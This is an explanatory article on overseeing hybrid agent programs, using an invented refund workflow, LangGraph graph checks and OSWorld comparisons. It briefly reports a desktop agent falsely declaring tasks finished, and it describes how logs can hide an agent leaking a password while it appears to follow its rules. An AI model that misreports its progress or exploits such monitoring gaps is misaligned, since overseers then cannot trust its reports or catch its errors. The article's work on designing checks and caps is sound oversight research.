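# Hybrid agent programs: reviewing the fixed code and monitoring the language-model calls inside it

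## What a hybrid agent program is and why its oversight has two parts

A hybrid agent program is ordinary software in which code fixes the order of the steps and a language model carries out some of them. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. It usually handles the steps that programmers have never managed to write good rules for, such as working out what an email is about, judging a photograph, summarising a page or drafting a letter. Code still handles steps such as looking up a record, comparing two numbers and making a payment.

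The opposite design is the model-run agent, in which the model chooses the next step, the tool to use and when to stop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, uses "agent" only for the model-run design and "workflow" for systems that follow "predefined code paths". LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph toolkit, makes the same distinction in its documentation. Other sources use "agent" for both designs, so an approver learns very little about a product's design from seeing the word on its label.

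Many companies run hybrid programs. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with live or pilot systems and found that 16 had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. The teams wanted control and places where a human expert could check the work. Only one let its system explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. The interviewers began with teams in their own professional network and finished in November 2025, so the result is better evidence of why engineers choose this design than of its market share today.

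### One task done three ways

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the small job of fetching eight web pages, summarising each one and writing a report.

A conventional program can reliably fetch the eight pages with a loop that visits them in order, but it summarises them badly because the programmer has to use a fixed rule, such as copying the first paragraph. The rule gives the same result for the same page every time, whether or not that result is a good summary.

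A model-run agent starts with the goal and a tool for fetching pages. It will probably summarise the pages well, but the model also decides which page to fetch next and when the job is finished. Qi and colleagues imagine it fetching the first page twice, skipping the fifth or stopping early. They offer this as an illustration and do not count how often it happens. A strong model of late 2026 would probably get through all eight pages without these mistakes, but no line of code guarantees that it will visit them all.

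The hybrid version keeps the loop and asks the model only for the summaries:

```
for each page in the list of eight:
    text = fetch(page)
    summary = ask_model("Summarise this page: {text}")
```

The last line is a call site, a place in the code where the program sends a prompt to a model and uses the answer. The `{text}` in the prompt is a placeholder, a slot that the program fills at run time, here with the words of the page. The loop is the program's control flow, the order in which its steps run, including branches and repetitions. It visits all eight pages whatever the model writes back, but it does not affect whether the summaries are accurate.

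An engineer at the company Imprint describes one case in *Building an internal agent*. Staff posted pull requests (proposed code changes that need a colleague's review) in a chat channel, and often forgot to mark the ones that had been merged. The engineer gave a model tools to read the last ten messages, check each request and add the mark. This worked well except that the model sometimes marked requests that hadn't been merged, and colleagues then ignored those requests. The team moved the control flow into a Python script that has the same tools and can call a model where one helps. The team still starts every new workflow with a model controlling the steps, and rewrites the workflows that turn out to be unreliable or slow.

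The hybrid design is less useful for tasks whose steps nobody knows in advance, such as open-ended research. Qi and colleagues concede this, and Anthropic recommends model-run agents for problems where the number of steps is hard to predict.

The boundary is also less clear than the definitions suggest. A program with fixed control flow can still take different paths on different runs, because it can use the model's output to select the next stage from branches that a programmer wrote. A harder case is a call site that gives the model its own tools, which the scripts at Imprint allow. The surrounding code still controls when the model starts and what happens to its answer, but within that step the system is a model-run agent, and an overseer has to treat it as one.

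### DSPy, workflow graphs and code-as-policies

A reviewer may well meet code that a team wrote itself instead of using a framework. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and 17 had built their systems on direct calls to a model. In the accompanying survey, a quarter of deployed systems used LangChain or LangGraph, and 9% used a prompt optimiser such as DSPy. The literature still focuses on the named frameworks, and each divides the work between code and model differently.

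DSPy is a Python framework in which the developer declares the inputs and outputs of a model call and the framework words the prompt. A declaration can be as short as `context, question -> answer` (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023, *DSPy*). The developer's Python code fixes the named inputs and outputs of each call and the order in which the calls run, and the model supplies the answers. An optimiser, which rewrites prompts or selects examples to raise a score on sample data, can supply much of the prompt, so the model may receive text that nobody on the team wrote. DSPy also has a ready-made component, ReAct, that lets the model choose which tools to use, so a program that uses it contains a model-run agent.

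A workflow graph represents control flow as steps (nodes) and the permitted transitions between them (edges). LangGraph is a toolkit for building such graphs. According to LangChain's *Graph API* documentation for LangGraph, nodes and edges are both ordinary functions, and either may call a model. The code fixes which nodes exist and which nodes can follow each one. A model may supply what a node writes into the program's shared data or, on a conditional edge, choose the next node.

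In code-as-policies programs, a model writes the control flow too. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a language model commands for a robot. When the command was to move right until it sees the apple, the model returned a short loop that keeps the robot moving until an object detector reports an apple. The model writes a new program for each command, but people decide which functions the generated code can call and set up a check that rejects certain dangerous constructions before anything runs. While the program runs, it calls other models. A vision model locates objects, and in some programs a language model works out which object a phrase like "the left most block" refers to. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the infrastructure that people provide, such as tools, sandboxes and permission limits, from the code that an agent creates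 during a task. A robot program of this sort belongs with the agent's own code, and anyone who wants to review it has to do so after the model writes it and before it runs.

### Where the idea came from

The safety argument for this design is older than most of the tools. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the research organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit, contrasts two grounds for trusting a system. Supervising outcomes means adjusting the whole system until its results score well. The worry was that a capable system would learn to game the score. Supervising process means breaking the task into steps that a person can understand, and trusting the result because each step does its proper job. Ought expected most systems to fall between the two. Hybrid agent programs do, because people choose the steps but some steps run on a neural network whose inner workings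 nobody designed piece by piece.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, made this a routine at Ought. They ran a language-model program on questions with known answers, opened the trace (the recorded sequence of events in one run), found the step that had failed and repaired it. On one task, stating which placebo a medical trial had used, accuracy on unseen papers was 65%, compared with 25% for a simpler baseline. Monitoring is harder than this kind of debugging because a business that handles live requests doesn't have the correct answers to check against.

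*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, May 2023) described in general terms a practice that several groups had already begun. An ordinary program tracks the task's progress and gives each model call only the material for its own step. The paper's example program answered yes-or-no questions by selecting relevant paragraphs from a large collection and then building an argument one step at a time. It reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for the same model reasoning in a single prompt.

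The model they used is long obsolete, but one detail of the experiment is still relevant. In their first attempt at the filtering step, they asked the model whether a paragraph was relevant to the question. It was right 53% of the time, on a test where random guessing would score 50%. The loop around that call was sound, and they discovered the problem because they tested the call by itself. They replaced it with a method that ranked the paragraphs by how likely each one made the question.

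### The refund program

The same mixture of sound code and doubtful judgement turns up in more ordinary settings. Take an invented online shop that refunds goods which arrive damaged, and whose program handles 400 refund requests a day:

```
for each new email:
    kind = CALL 1 ("Is this a refund request? {email}")
    if kind is "no": forward it to the support desk, stop
    order = look up the order in the shop's database
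    if the database shows an earlier refund: send to staff, stop
    verdict = CALL 2 ("Is the item damaged? {email} {photo}")
    if verdict is "damaged" and order.price is $200 or less:
        pay the refund
    if verdict is "damaged" and order.price is above $200:
        send the case to staff
    reply = CALL 3 ("Draft a reply. {email} {outcome}")
    send the reply
```

The program has three call sites. Call 1 classifies the email, call 2 judges from the text and a photograph whether the item is damaged, and call 3 drafts the reply, where `{outcome}` is a note of what the code has just done. Code handles the lookup, the comparison with $200 and the payment. The price comes from the shop's database, so no model call can set the amount.

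The prompt for call 2 looks harmless because it asks about a photograph and doesn't mention money. A reviewer who saw only that prompt wouldn't know that the lines after it turn the answer into a payment. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses a customer-support system with five prompts to make the general point that success rate, cost and resistance to hostile input are properties of the whole system and can't be seen in any single prompt.

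### Reading the code and watching it run

Someone has to approve this program, and someone has to watch it. The approver mainly uses static review, which means examining the code, graph, prompts and settings without running the program. The person watching it uses runtime monitoring, which means checking what the program and its model calls do while it runs.

Static review of the refund program gives a complete list of what it can do to the outside world: forward an email, automatically pay a refund of up to $200, send a case to staff and send a reply. A reviewer can also calculate the most it could pay out in a day without judging how good the model is. At 400 requests a day, the program would pay out $80,000 if call 2 returned "damaged" every time and every item cost $200. The reviewer will notice, however, that no line of the code limits the number of requests, so the total could be higher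 on a busier day.

Reviewers cannot make a complete list like this for a model-run agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, finds that static analysis can verify only finite workflow graphs that developers specify in advance, not plans that a system makes up as it goes. The survey also calls such improvised plans the dominant mode in realistic deployments, which is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' interviews, where 16 of 20 teams used workflows specified in advance. Researchers and companies may have different systems in mind. Either way, a shop that writes its refund process as fixed code has the kind of system that static analysis suits best.

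Reading the code shows what the set-up permits. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) explain that a warning from static analysis means the configuration allows a bad run, whether or not one has ever happened. Their example is a path that lets a system issue a refund before anything has confirmed that the goods were returned.

None of this shows whether call 2 is right. The line that tests for "damaged" is the same whether the model judges 99 or 70 of every 100 photographs correctly. Conventional program analysis can assume that a condition has a fixed meaning. Barke and Murali list this among the assumptions that do not carry over, because a fallible model may decide whether food counts as "rotten". The shop's "damaged" is the same sort of condition. Suppose that call 2 wrongly approves 12 of the day's 400 requests. All 12 runs follow permitted paths, and the code does what its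 programmer intended. Somebody has to compare the answers with the photographs to find the mistakes.

The same program can also give different answers to the same input. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) collects evidence that models configured for repeatable output can still vary from one run to the next. A customer who sends the same photograph twice could be refused a refund the first time and get one the second, even though the code hasn't changed.

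The reviewer and the monitor can both work from a contract, which states what a model call may assume about its input and what its output must satisfy. For example, call 2 might be allowed to assume that its input is an email followed by a photograph of the item, and be required to return exactly "damaged" or "not damaged", whichever is true of the item. Code can enforce the choice of words but not the truth of the answer. Static review can check that the code does enforce the wording, and that the program does something safe when the model returns anything else. *Compiled AI* (2026), which proposes systems of this general shape, divides its safeguards in much the same way. The fixed code gets static analysis, type checks, security scans and regression tests. The model calls get fixed output formats, fallback rules, monitoring for drift (a gradual change in the answers) and thresholds for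 passing a case to a human.

Although the most likely errors are in the model's answers, monitoring isn't enough, because it covers only the runs that happen. Suppose the programmer had added a branch for when the model service is down and call 2 gets no answer and, to avoid keeping customers waiting, had made that branch treat the item as damaged. The service might go months without an outage, and a shop that checked every output during those months would find no trace of the problem, because the branch had never run. During the first outage, the program would refund every request up to $200. Anyone reading the code to check what happens when the service is down would find the line in minutes.

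A monitor also cannot detect what the program fails to record. Barke and Murali imagine a rule under which an agent may reply to a sender after reading that sender's email. If the agent reads the email, leaks a password and then replies, a log of emails read and sent would show only that it followed the rule. Similarly, if the refund program stored call 2's one-word verdict but deleted the photograph, its log would show 400 verdicts a day that nobody could check.

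## Listing the model calls and what each one can decide

An approver's first job is to list every call site in the program and what each answer can make the program do. Listing the refund program's three calls takes a few minutes because they are easy to find. Larger programs take longer because much of what shapes a model's answer lies outside the line of code that makes the call. Barke and Murali describe an agent's "program" as scattered across prompts, tools, memories and workflow code, so the list has to cover all of these.

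### Making the inventory

Each entry gives the model and its exact version, the prompt, the placeholders, the type of output, any tools the model can use, and the code that consumes the answer. For the refund program the list looks like this:

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | text model, fixed version | vision model, fixed version | text model, fixed version |
| Prompt | "Is this a refund request?" | "Is the item damaged?" | "Draft a reply." |
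| Placeholders | email | email, photo | email, outcome |
| Expected output | "yes" or "no" | "damaged" or "not damaged" | free text |
| Tools | none | none | none |
| Code that uses the answer | forwards the email and stops on "no", otherwise continues | pays or sends to staff on "damaged", otherwise continues to the reply | sends the text to the customer |

The last row takes the most work, because the reviewer has to follow each answer through the code. In this program, both uses of "otherwise" are faults. If call 1 returns "Not a refund request" instead of "no", the test for "no" fails and the program treats an ordinary complaint as a refund request. If call 2 returns "The vase is damaged" instead of "damaged", the program pays the customer nothing, alerts nobody and goes on to draft a reply. Both faults can be fixed by having the code compare each answer with the permitted words and send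 the case to staff if it matches none of them.

Model calls can be hard to find in the code. In the reference implementation that Qi and colleagues describe, a programmer marks an ordinary Python function with a label and writes the prompt as its docstring, the description beneath the function's name. The function contains no other code. When the program calls it, the framework fills in the prompt, sends it to a model and converts the reply to the declared type, so the call looks like any other function call in the code. A reviewer who searched for the name of a model provider would miss it. The developer Fzkuji advertises this arrangement as "Docstring = Prompt" in *OpenProgram*, a toolkit built on this approach. An edit that looks like a correction to a comment can therefore change what the model does.

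The model that the code calls may depend on the machine running it. Unless the programmer names a provider, the toolkit looks for three command-line tools and then three web services, and uses the first one it finds. The same code could call a Claude model on a developer's laptop and a Gemini model on the company's server. The inventory should therefore record which model the live system calls, even if the team tested with another.

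A settings file can also determine what a model controls. At Imprint, the company whose staff wanted merged pull requests marked, one line of configuration puts a script in control of a workflow. According to *Building an internal agent*, a model takes control if that line is missing. Deleting the line could therefore turn a hybrid program into a model-run agent, and a reviewer who read only the Python would not see the change.

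The reviewer can check the finished list by running the program on sample requests and comparing the list with the provider's record of calls. Any call that doesn't match a site on the list comes from a site the reviewer missed. Retries can add extra records, since a call site that allows three attempts can produce three records for one answer. The check can't find calls on branches that the samples never reach, so it supplements reading the code.

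### Ranking calls by what the answer can do

The approver can then sort the call sites by how much each answer controls. The order below runs from least control to most.

| What the answer does | Example | What the code still fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fills a text field | the reply to a customer | every step |
| Supplies a value to a calculation | how many seconds to wait | every step, and the range of the value if the code checks it |
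| Chooses a branch | "damaged" leads to a payment | the full set of routes |
| Decides when a loop ends | "this draft is good enough" | the steps in each round, and the number of rounds if there is a limit |
| Names the next step | "search again", from a list of five | the list of steps |
| Becomes code that the program runs | a robot's movement loop | which functions the code can reach, if a sandbox restricts it |
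| Starts a sub-agent with tools | "investigate this complaint" | which tools the sub-agent has, and any limits on their use |

The ranking measures how much each call controls, and a call that controls little can still do harm. Call 3 only fills a text field, but the text goes out under the shop's name and could promise the customer a second refund. Values also deserve more suspicion than their place in the table suggests. If the shop asked a model to read the price from a photographed receipt instead of looking it up, a misplaced decimal point would change the payment. It could also change the branch, because the code compares the price with $200. For a refund tool, Barke and Murali suggest checking that the amount is above zero and no more than the order's total.

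As long as the model's answers only choose branches, a reviewer can write out every route through the program. An email to the refund program can take five routes. The program can forward it to the support desk, send it to staff because of an earlier refund, pay and reply, send it to staff as an expensive case and reply, or reply without paying. The model's answers influence which of these routes an email takes, but they can't add a new one.

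This is harder if a model decides when a loop ends. Fzkuji's toolkit includes a function that revises work until it passes a review against a chosen standard, from "high_school" to "professor". If the code limits the loop to ten rounds, a reviewer knows the longest possible run. Without a limit, the program could keep revising indefinitely, adding charges for model calls.

Control flow can't fairly be called fixed when a model repeatedly chooses the next step inside a loop. If it picks from five steps on each of 15 turns, there are 5¹⁵ possible sequences, or about 30 billion. A reviewer can still check which five steps the code allows and when the loop must stop. But nobody can read through every sequence, and a step that should come before a payment may run after it or not at all. If the model chooses the next step only once, at a known point, that choice is just a branch with several exits.

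Two common precautions do not restore a fixed order of steps. A program can force the model to answer in a set format, which ensures that it names a real step, but Qi and colleagues point out that the sequence can still leave out a step or end early. They make a similar objection to systems in which a model writes a complete plan and code carries it out, because the code will carry out a bad plan as written.

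By this test, the paper's own approach is only partly fixed. According to the abstract, the model "cannot alter the program's execution path". But later in the paper, an open-ended job such as exploring code for security problems runs as a loop in which the program sets the maximum number of steps and the model decides what to do at each one. The paper lists this flexibility as an advantage over LangGraph, where the developer declares the nodes and edges before the run. Each description fits some programs written in this style, so an approver who hears that "code controls the flow" needs to ask which model calls choose the next step, and how often.

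Generated code can also make the inventory out of date while the program runs. Fzkuji describes a function, `create`, that writes a new model-calling function from a description, and another, `fix`, that rewrites a function after it fails. Searching for those names won't reliably find this behaviour, because in version 0.5.0 of OpenProgram the agent writes new functions with its ordinary file-editing tools rather than dedicated commands. Qi and colleagues would accept a replacement function only if it passes all of the original's tests, after which it runs like any other code. This is a useful safeguard, but the approver has read only the old function, and the tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

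A sub-agent with its own tools belongs at the top of the ranking. Fzkuji's toolkit has a function that gives a model "full freedom" to complete a single task, and at Imprint a script can start a sub-agent with full access to the company's tools. Barke and Murali list the rule that a sub-agent should never hold permissions its parent lacks. This is a sensible minimum, but it would restrict little at Imprint, where the parent script already has the same tools and permissions as the model. The approver should ask which tools the job needs and remove the rest.

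### What the code guarantees, and the refund bound

Qi and colleagues state that ordinary code guarantees that a loop written to run *n* times does so, and that a branch runs if and only if its condition holds. In the refund program, the code therefore guarantees that a payment follows a verdict of "damaged", but not that the verdict is true.

Code can also limit the number of steps, the available tools and the money spent, in both hybrid programs and model-run workflows. Imprint's model-run workflows, for example, go through software that loads an approved set of tools and stops excessive tool use. A hybrid program adds a guaranteed order of steps, so that the check for an earlier refund, for instance, always comes before the payment.

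The refund program has no such limit. Its worst case of $80,000 a day is $200 × *N*, with *N* at the usual 400 requests, and the shop can't control *N*, because anyone can send an email. A daily cap of $5,000 takes a few more lines:

```
if verdict is "damaged" and order.price is $200 or less:
    if paid_today + order.price is $5,000 or less:
        paid_today = paid_today + order.price
        pay the refund
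    else:
        send the case to staff
```

The program can now pay out at most $200 × *N* or $5,000 a day, whichever is smaller. This limit holds even if the model is wrong every time, the provider replaces it with a worse one, or a customer finds wording that always persuades it. At the maximum price of $200, the $5,000 cap allows 25 refunds a day.

A reviewer still has to check how the cap works. A busy shop may run two copies of the program at once. If both read a total of $4,800 and each pays $200, the shop has paid $5,200. The copies therefore need one shared total, and each must reserve its amount in a single operation that the other can't interrupt. The total also has to survive a restart. The check is safest inside the payment function, so that a branch somebody adds later can't bypass it.

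The cap doesn't distinguish good refunds from bad ones. If false claims use up the $5,000 by noon, customers with genuine claims wait for staff all afternoon. A persistent error that stays within the cap could still cost up to $1,825,000 in a year, so someone has to notice if the program reaches the cap every day. The cap also doesn't limit wrongful refusals. If call 2 returned "not damaged" every time, the program would refuse every customer with a broken item, and nothing in the code would stop it. To catch this, the shop could send a sample of refusals to staff, or send all of them once refusals pass a daily number.

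### Do sampled control decisions compound?

Limits like these would be reason enough to put some decisions in code. Qi and colleagues go further and argue that a model should not control the steps of a structured task at all. They reason that a language model samples each output from a probability distribution, and when the model runs the task, those outputs include decisions about what to do next. Each of these decisions has some chance of being wrong, whereas a loop written in code has no such chance of miscounting. The chance that all the model's decisions are right shrinks as the task gets longer, and a better model only slows the decline.

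They give no figures. If each decision is independently right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the run, a run of *n* decisions succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per decision, a run of 100 succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Right per decision | 8 decisions | 100 decisions | 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

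The table supports the claim that a better model can't provide a guarantee. It also shows that a model with a tenth of the error rate raises the success rate over 100 decisions from 37% to 90%. A team might accept the remaining risk for a report on eight web pages, but with 400 payments a day, a guaranteed order takes so little work to write that there's hardly a reason to go without it.

The assumption that one mistake ruins the run is the weakest part of the calculation. A model can notice a mistake and go back, as people usually do. If it repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes without doing other damage, the success rate becomes (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ. If *p* is 99% and the model repairs nine in ten mistakes, the success rate over 100 decisions rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. Qi and colleagues reply that retrying is itself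 a sampled decision, because the model chooses whether to retry, what to retry and when to give up. They are right, so recovery can't provide a guarantee either, but this doesn't show that long runs usually fail.

Agents that operate a computer provide some evidence about recovery from mistakes. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, built an agent in which a model chooses each action from a screenshot, and tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. In one run, the agent had to turn a presentation's slide numbers red. It changed one master slide and declared the task finished, but a separate check rejected the claim because the number was still grey. The agent looked up instructions, found and changed a second master slide, then declared success again without saving the file. The check rejected this too, and the agent completed the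 task by saving the file. Under the simple calculation, either mistake would have meant failure.

With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, this agent completed 64.1% of the 361 tasks when limited to 15 steps and 71.7% when limited to 100. The extra steps therefore helped the agent finish more tasks than they caused it to fail. This doesn't refute the compounding argument, because raising the step limit doesn't make the tasks longer.

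The mistakes weren't spread evenly over the steps, either. Even without a mechanism for breaking out of loops, the agent spent only 3.2% of its steps stuck in them. Its main weakness was deciding when to stop. With the completion check, it still wrongly declared success on 91 tasks, and such claims ended about nine in ten of its failed runs. Removing the completion check lowered the score by 2.9 percentage points, whereas removing the loop-breaker made almost no difference. With a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a limit of 50 steps, the agent scored better without the completion check. These results suggest that an overseer should first put the decision to stop under outside control, preferably with a test that doesn't rely on another model's opinion, such as code that checks whether a file has been saved.

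Results on longer tasks are more favorable to Qi and colleagues' view. The leaderboard site Steel reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long tasks. In a run by the company Snorkel with up to 500 steps per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.7% with partial credit but fully completed only 27.3% of the tasks. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these figures are not the current limit. We would expect this gap if an agent gets most parts of a long task right but fails the whole task because of a few mistakes. However, the partial-credit score doesn't show whether those mistakes concerned control or something else, such as misreading the screen.

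The same arithmetic applies to judgements inside a hybrid program. If a program makes 100 model calls whose answers all have to be right, and each is right 99% of the time, all 100 will be right in about 37% of runs. Moving the loop into code prevents skipped steps but leaves the other sources of error, so each call's error rate needs to be measured separately.

### The OSWorld comparison

To support their argument, Qi and colleagues report that their agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, scored 86.8% on the original OSWorld with at most 15 steps. The same model without their program scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps. They attribute the advantage to required steps that "always run in the prescribed order", but the two systems differed in more than whether the program or the model controlled the loop.

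The two totals cover different tasks. The 86.8% comes from the three parts of the benchmark that their agent targets. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists the 72.1% as a score for the whole benchmark, which also includes office programs. Comparing the parts separately is fairer, and Han and colleagues' results allow a comparison at 15 steps on two of them:

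| Part of the benchmark | Qi and colleagues, 15 steps | Sonnet 4.6 alone, 100 steps | Han and colleagues with Sonnet 4.6, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 93.5% | 78.5% | not given separately |
| Several applications | 80.0% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Operating system | 100% | 91.7% | 83.3% |

The lead remains, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain it, but the equipment might. OpenProgram's installation notes list a separate detector for buttons and icons, as well as software that reads text on the screen. Agents often fail this kind of task by clicking in the wrong place, and a good detector would help whether code or a model ran the loop. Han and colleagues treat the 72.1% score as a reference point, not an experimental control, because Anthropic's system used its own tools for controlling the computer and locating things on the screen.

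Memory could also have raised the score. In Fzkuji's description of *gui-agent*, the agent learns the elements of a screen when it first encounters them and reuses them in later sessions. Instructions in an earlier version had the agent save what it learned even during benchmarks, and named OSWorld as an example. Qi and colleagues do not report whether the tested agent started with an empty memory, so some of the score may reflect earlier practice on the same screens.

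The tested design may not have fixed much of the order anyway. In Fzkuji's description, the code repeats a cycle of observing the screen, verifying the last action, planning the next and carrying it out, with a default limit of 15 actions. The agent decides at each turn whether to click, type or scroll, which makes this a call that names the next step inside a loop in the ranking above. The code guarantees that the agent looks at the screen and checks its last action before it acts again. That may well be valuable, but it's a narrower benefit than fixing the steps of the task.

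Other leaderboard entries suggest that both the model and the software around it matter a great deal. On the whole benchmark, an agent from the company Pointer reached 81.5% with Sonnet 4.6, more than nine points above the model alone. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on the same benchmark with up to 100 steps and no added framework. The newer model's gain over Sonnet 4.6 was nearly as large as that of Qi and colleagues' program, though the two gains were measured on different sets of tasks.

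A direct test would keep the model, detector, memory, tasks and number of steps the same and change only whether code or the model controls the loop. Fzkuji's earlier version came close to providing the model-controlled half of this test, since it told the model "You ARE the agent loop" and used the same kinds of detection. Qi and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their result is good evidence that a well-equipped agent with a coded cycle can perform very well in few steps, but weak evidence that the coded cycle explains the performance.

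Their conclusion is also narrower than the argument about sampling might suggest. They make an exception for exploratory tasks and claim only that people should write known structure as code. The refund process has a known structure, but an investigation into why customers keep receiving broken vases may not. For that investigation, the shop could reasonably let a model choose the steps, with a limit on how many it takes and no access to the payment function.

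## Checking a workflow graph before deployment

The refund program has only five routes, so a reviewer can list them by hand. If a team writes the program as a workflow graph, software can search the routes without running the program or calling a model, and can repeat the search whenever somebody changes the graph.

### How LangGraph builds a program

Suppose the shop rebuilds its program in LangGraph and moves staff approval into the program. An employee now approves or refuses the payment in three cases: the refund is expensive, the order has already had a refund, or the model's answer matches none of the permitted words. In the graph below, a vertical bar separates alternatives.

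```
START        -> classify
classify     -> forward | look_up | staff_review
forward      -> END
look_up      -> judge | staff_review
judge        -> pay | draft_reply | staff_review
staff_review -> pay | draft_reply
pay          -> draft_reply
draft_reply  -> send_reply
send_reply   -> END
```

Each name is a node, except START and END, which mark where a run begins and stops. The nodes share a set of named values called the state, which here includes the email, photo, order and verdict. A node reads the state, does its work and returns any values that have changed. For example, `judge` reads the email and photo, makes call 2 and returns a new verdict.

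A normal edge always leads to the same place, as from `pay` to `draft_reply`. Where there are alternatives, the developer adds a conditional edge with a router, a function that reads the state and returns the name of the next node. The router after `judge` contains the shop's $200 limit:

```
if verdict is "not damaged": go to draft_reply
if verdict is "damaged" and order.price is $200 or less: go to pay
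otherwise: go to staff_review
```

LangGraph runs the nodes in rounds, which LangChain calls super-steps. If a node has several normal edges, all their destinations run in parallel in the next round. A new value in the state normally replaces the old one. To keep both, the developer attaches a reducer, a function that combines them, for instance by adding each new value to a list.

A node calls the function `interrupt` to wait for an employee. LangGraph then saves the state and waits indefinitely for the answer. When the answer arrives, the node restarts from its first line, as LangChain explains, so any code before the `interrupt` call runs twice. If `staff_review` added a $300 refund to the day's total before pausing, it would count the refund twice.

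Two other mistakes can turn a pause into an unintended approval. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, which is how Python programs signal errors. A general error handler around the call can catch the exception, and the program may then continue without waiting. LangGraph also doesn't check the format of the employee's answer unless the developer declares one. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so careless code could read the word "no" as approval. These mistakes don't change the graph, so a reviewer has to read the node's code to find them.

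LangGraph checks part of the graph's structure when the developer compiles it, before running it. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) lists three checks in the source code of version 1.1.3: every node has a connection, every edge leads to a node that exists, and START leads somewhere. However, *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a graph that has an unconnected node and still compiles without an error. A team can test its own version by adding an unconnected node to a copy of the program and compiling it.

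### Six checks on the graph's shape

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts graphs from LangGraph and three other frameworks into a common form that labels each node as, for example, a model call, tool, router or human step. The tool then runs six checks on the converted graph.

| Check | What must hold | A fault it would find in a refund graph |
|---|---|---|
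| Reachable exits | A path leads from the start to every exit | No edge leads to END |
| No traps | Every node that a run can reach has a path to an exit | Two drafting nodes pass a reply back and forth forever |
| No dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge | `draft_reply` leads nowhere |
| Router shape | Every edge out of a router is conditional | A leftover normal edge runs as well as the router's choice |
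| Human step | The graph contains at least one human step | Somebody deleted `staff_review` |
| Declared tools | Every tool node names its tools | `pay` doesn't list the payment service |

When a check fails, the tool prints a path that leads to the fault. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so the program drafts these replies and never sends them. A team that tested only urgent emails would miss the fault, but the tool prints the path from the start to the step where the email gets stuck.

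The router check addresses a mistake that could be expensive for the shop. LangChain warns that if a node has a normal edge and also chooses its next step, the step on the edge and the chosen step can both run. Suppose `staff_review` has a normal edge to `pay`, and a developer later makes the node go to `draft_reply` when an employee refuses, but forgets to remove the old edge. The program then drafts a refusal and also pays the refund. Agentproof could miss this because it applies the check only to routers and gives each node a single kind, so it would treat `staff_review` as a human step.

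Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had built from common patterns and known mistakes. Five had structural defects, and ten lacked a human step that the policy required. Because they put defects in deliberately, the results show that the tool can find such defects but don't measure how common they are in real programs. Some of the ten were low-risk tasks that arguably didn't need a human.

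The tool checked an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second. The 18 workflows had between 5 and 12 nodes each, few enough to check by eye, so the tool's main advantage for programs of this size is that it can repeat the checks after every edit.

### Searching for a payment without approval

The basic human-step check is weak because a graph passes if it has one human step anywhere, even if no payment goes through it. Agentproof has an optional, stronger check in which the reviewer names the sensitive tools. The software then deletes every human step from the graph and searches from the start for a path to any of those tools. If it finds one, the program can use that tool without a human; otherwise, every path to those tools in the full graph goes through a human step.

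In the refund graph the sensitive tool is the payment. Deleting `staff_review` leaves these edges on the way to it:

```
START    -> classify
classify -> forward | look_up
look_up  -> judge
judge    -> pay | draft_reply
```

The search finds the path START → `classify` → `look_up` → `judge` → `pay`, so the graph fails the check. But the shop wants this path, because it automatically refunds items costing $200 or less. The graph shows that `judge` can lead to `pay`, but the price comparison is in the router's code. The warning would be the same if a developer had typed $2,000 instead of $200, or had reversed the comparison so that only expensive refunds skipped the staff. The reviewer therefore has to read the router's code to check the price rule.

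Splitting the payment into two tools is better than suppressing the warning. Agentproof allows suppression for a chosen node, but that could also hide a real bypass that somebody adds later. The first tool, `pay_small`, checks the amount itself and rejects anything above $200. The second, `pay_any`, has no limit, and only `staff_review` leads to it. The reviewer names `pay_any` as the sensitive tool. With `staff_review` deleted, nothing leads to `pay_any`, so the graph passes. If the router sends a $900 refund to `pay_small` by mistake, the tool rejects it.

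The same search works for any step that must come before another. Deleting `look_up` from the original graph leaves the path START → `classify` → `staff_review` → `pay`, which this time is a real fault. An earlier repair created this path by sending unrecognised answers from call 1 to staff. An employee could approve a payment for an order that the program had never looked up, without a price from the database or a check for an earlier refund. The shop could fix this by giving unrecognised answers a separate review step that leads to `look_up`.

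These checks depend on identifying the human steps correctly. For LangGraph programs, Agentproof looks for the word "human" in the node's name, so it would misclassify `staff_review` and report that the refund graph has no human step. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a node named `human_readable_summary` would count as an approval and the search would miss an unapproved payment after it.

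Xavier and colleagues plan to look for two LangGraph settings, `interrupt_before` and `interrupt_after`, which pause a program at a fixed node. This would miss many approvals, because LangChain advises developers to call `interrupt` for approvals instead of using those settings. That call can be anywhere in a node or a tool and can depend on a condition. For now, developers should label the approval steps themselves, and a reviewer should confirm that the program always pauses at each one.

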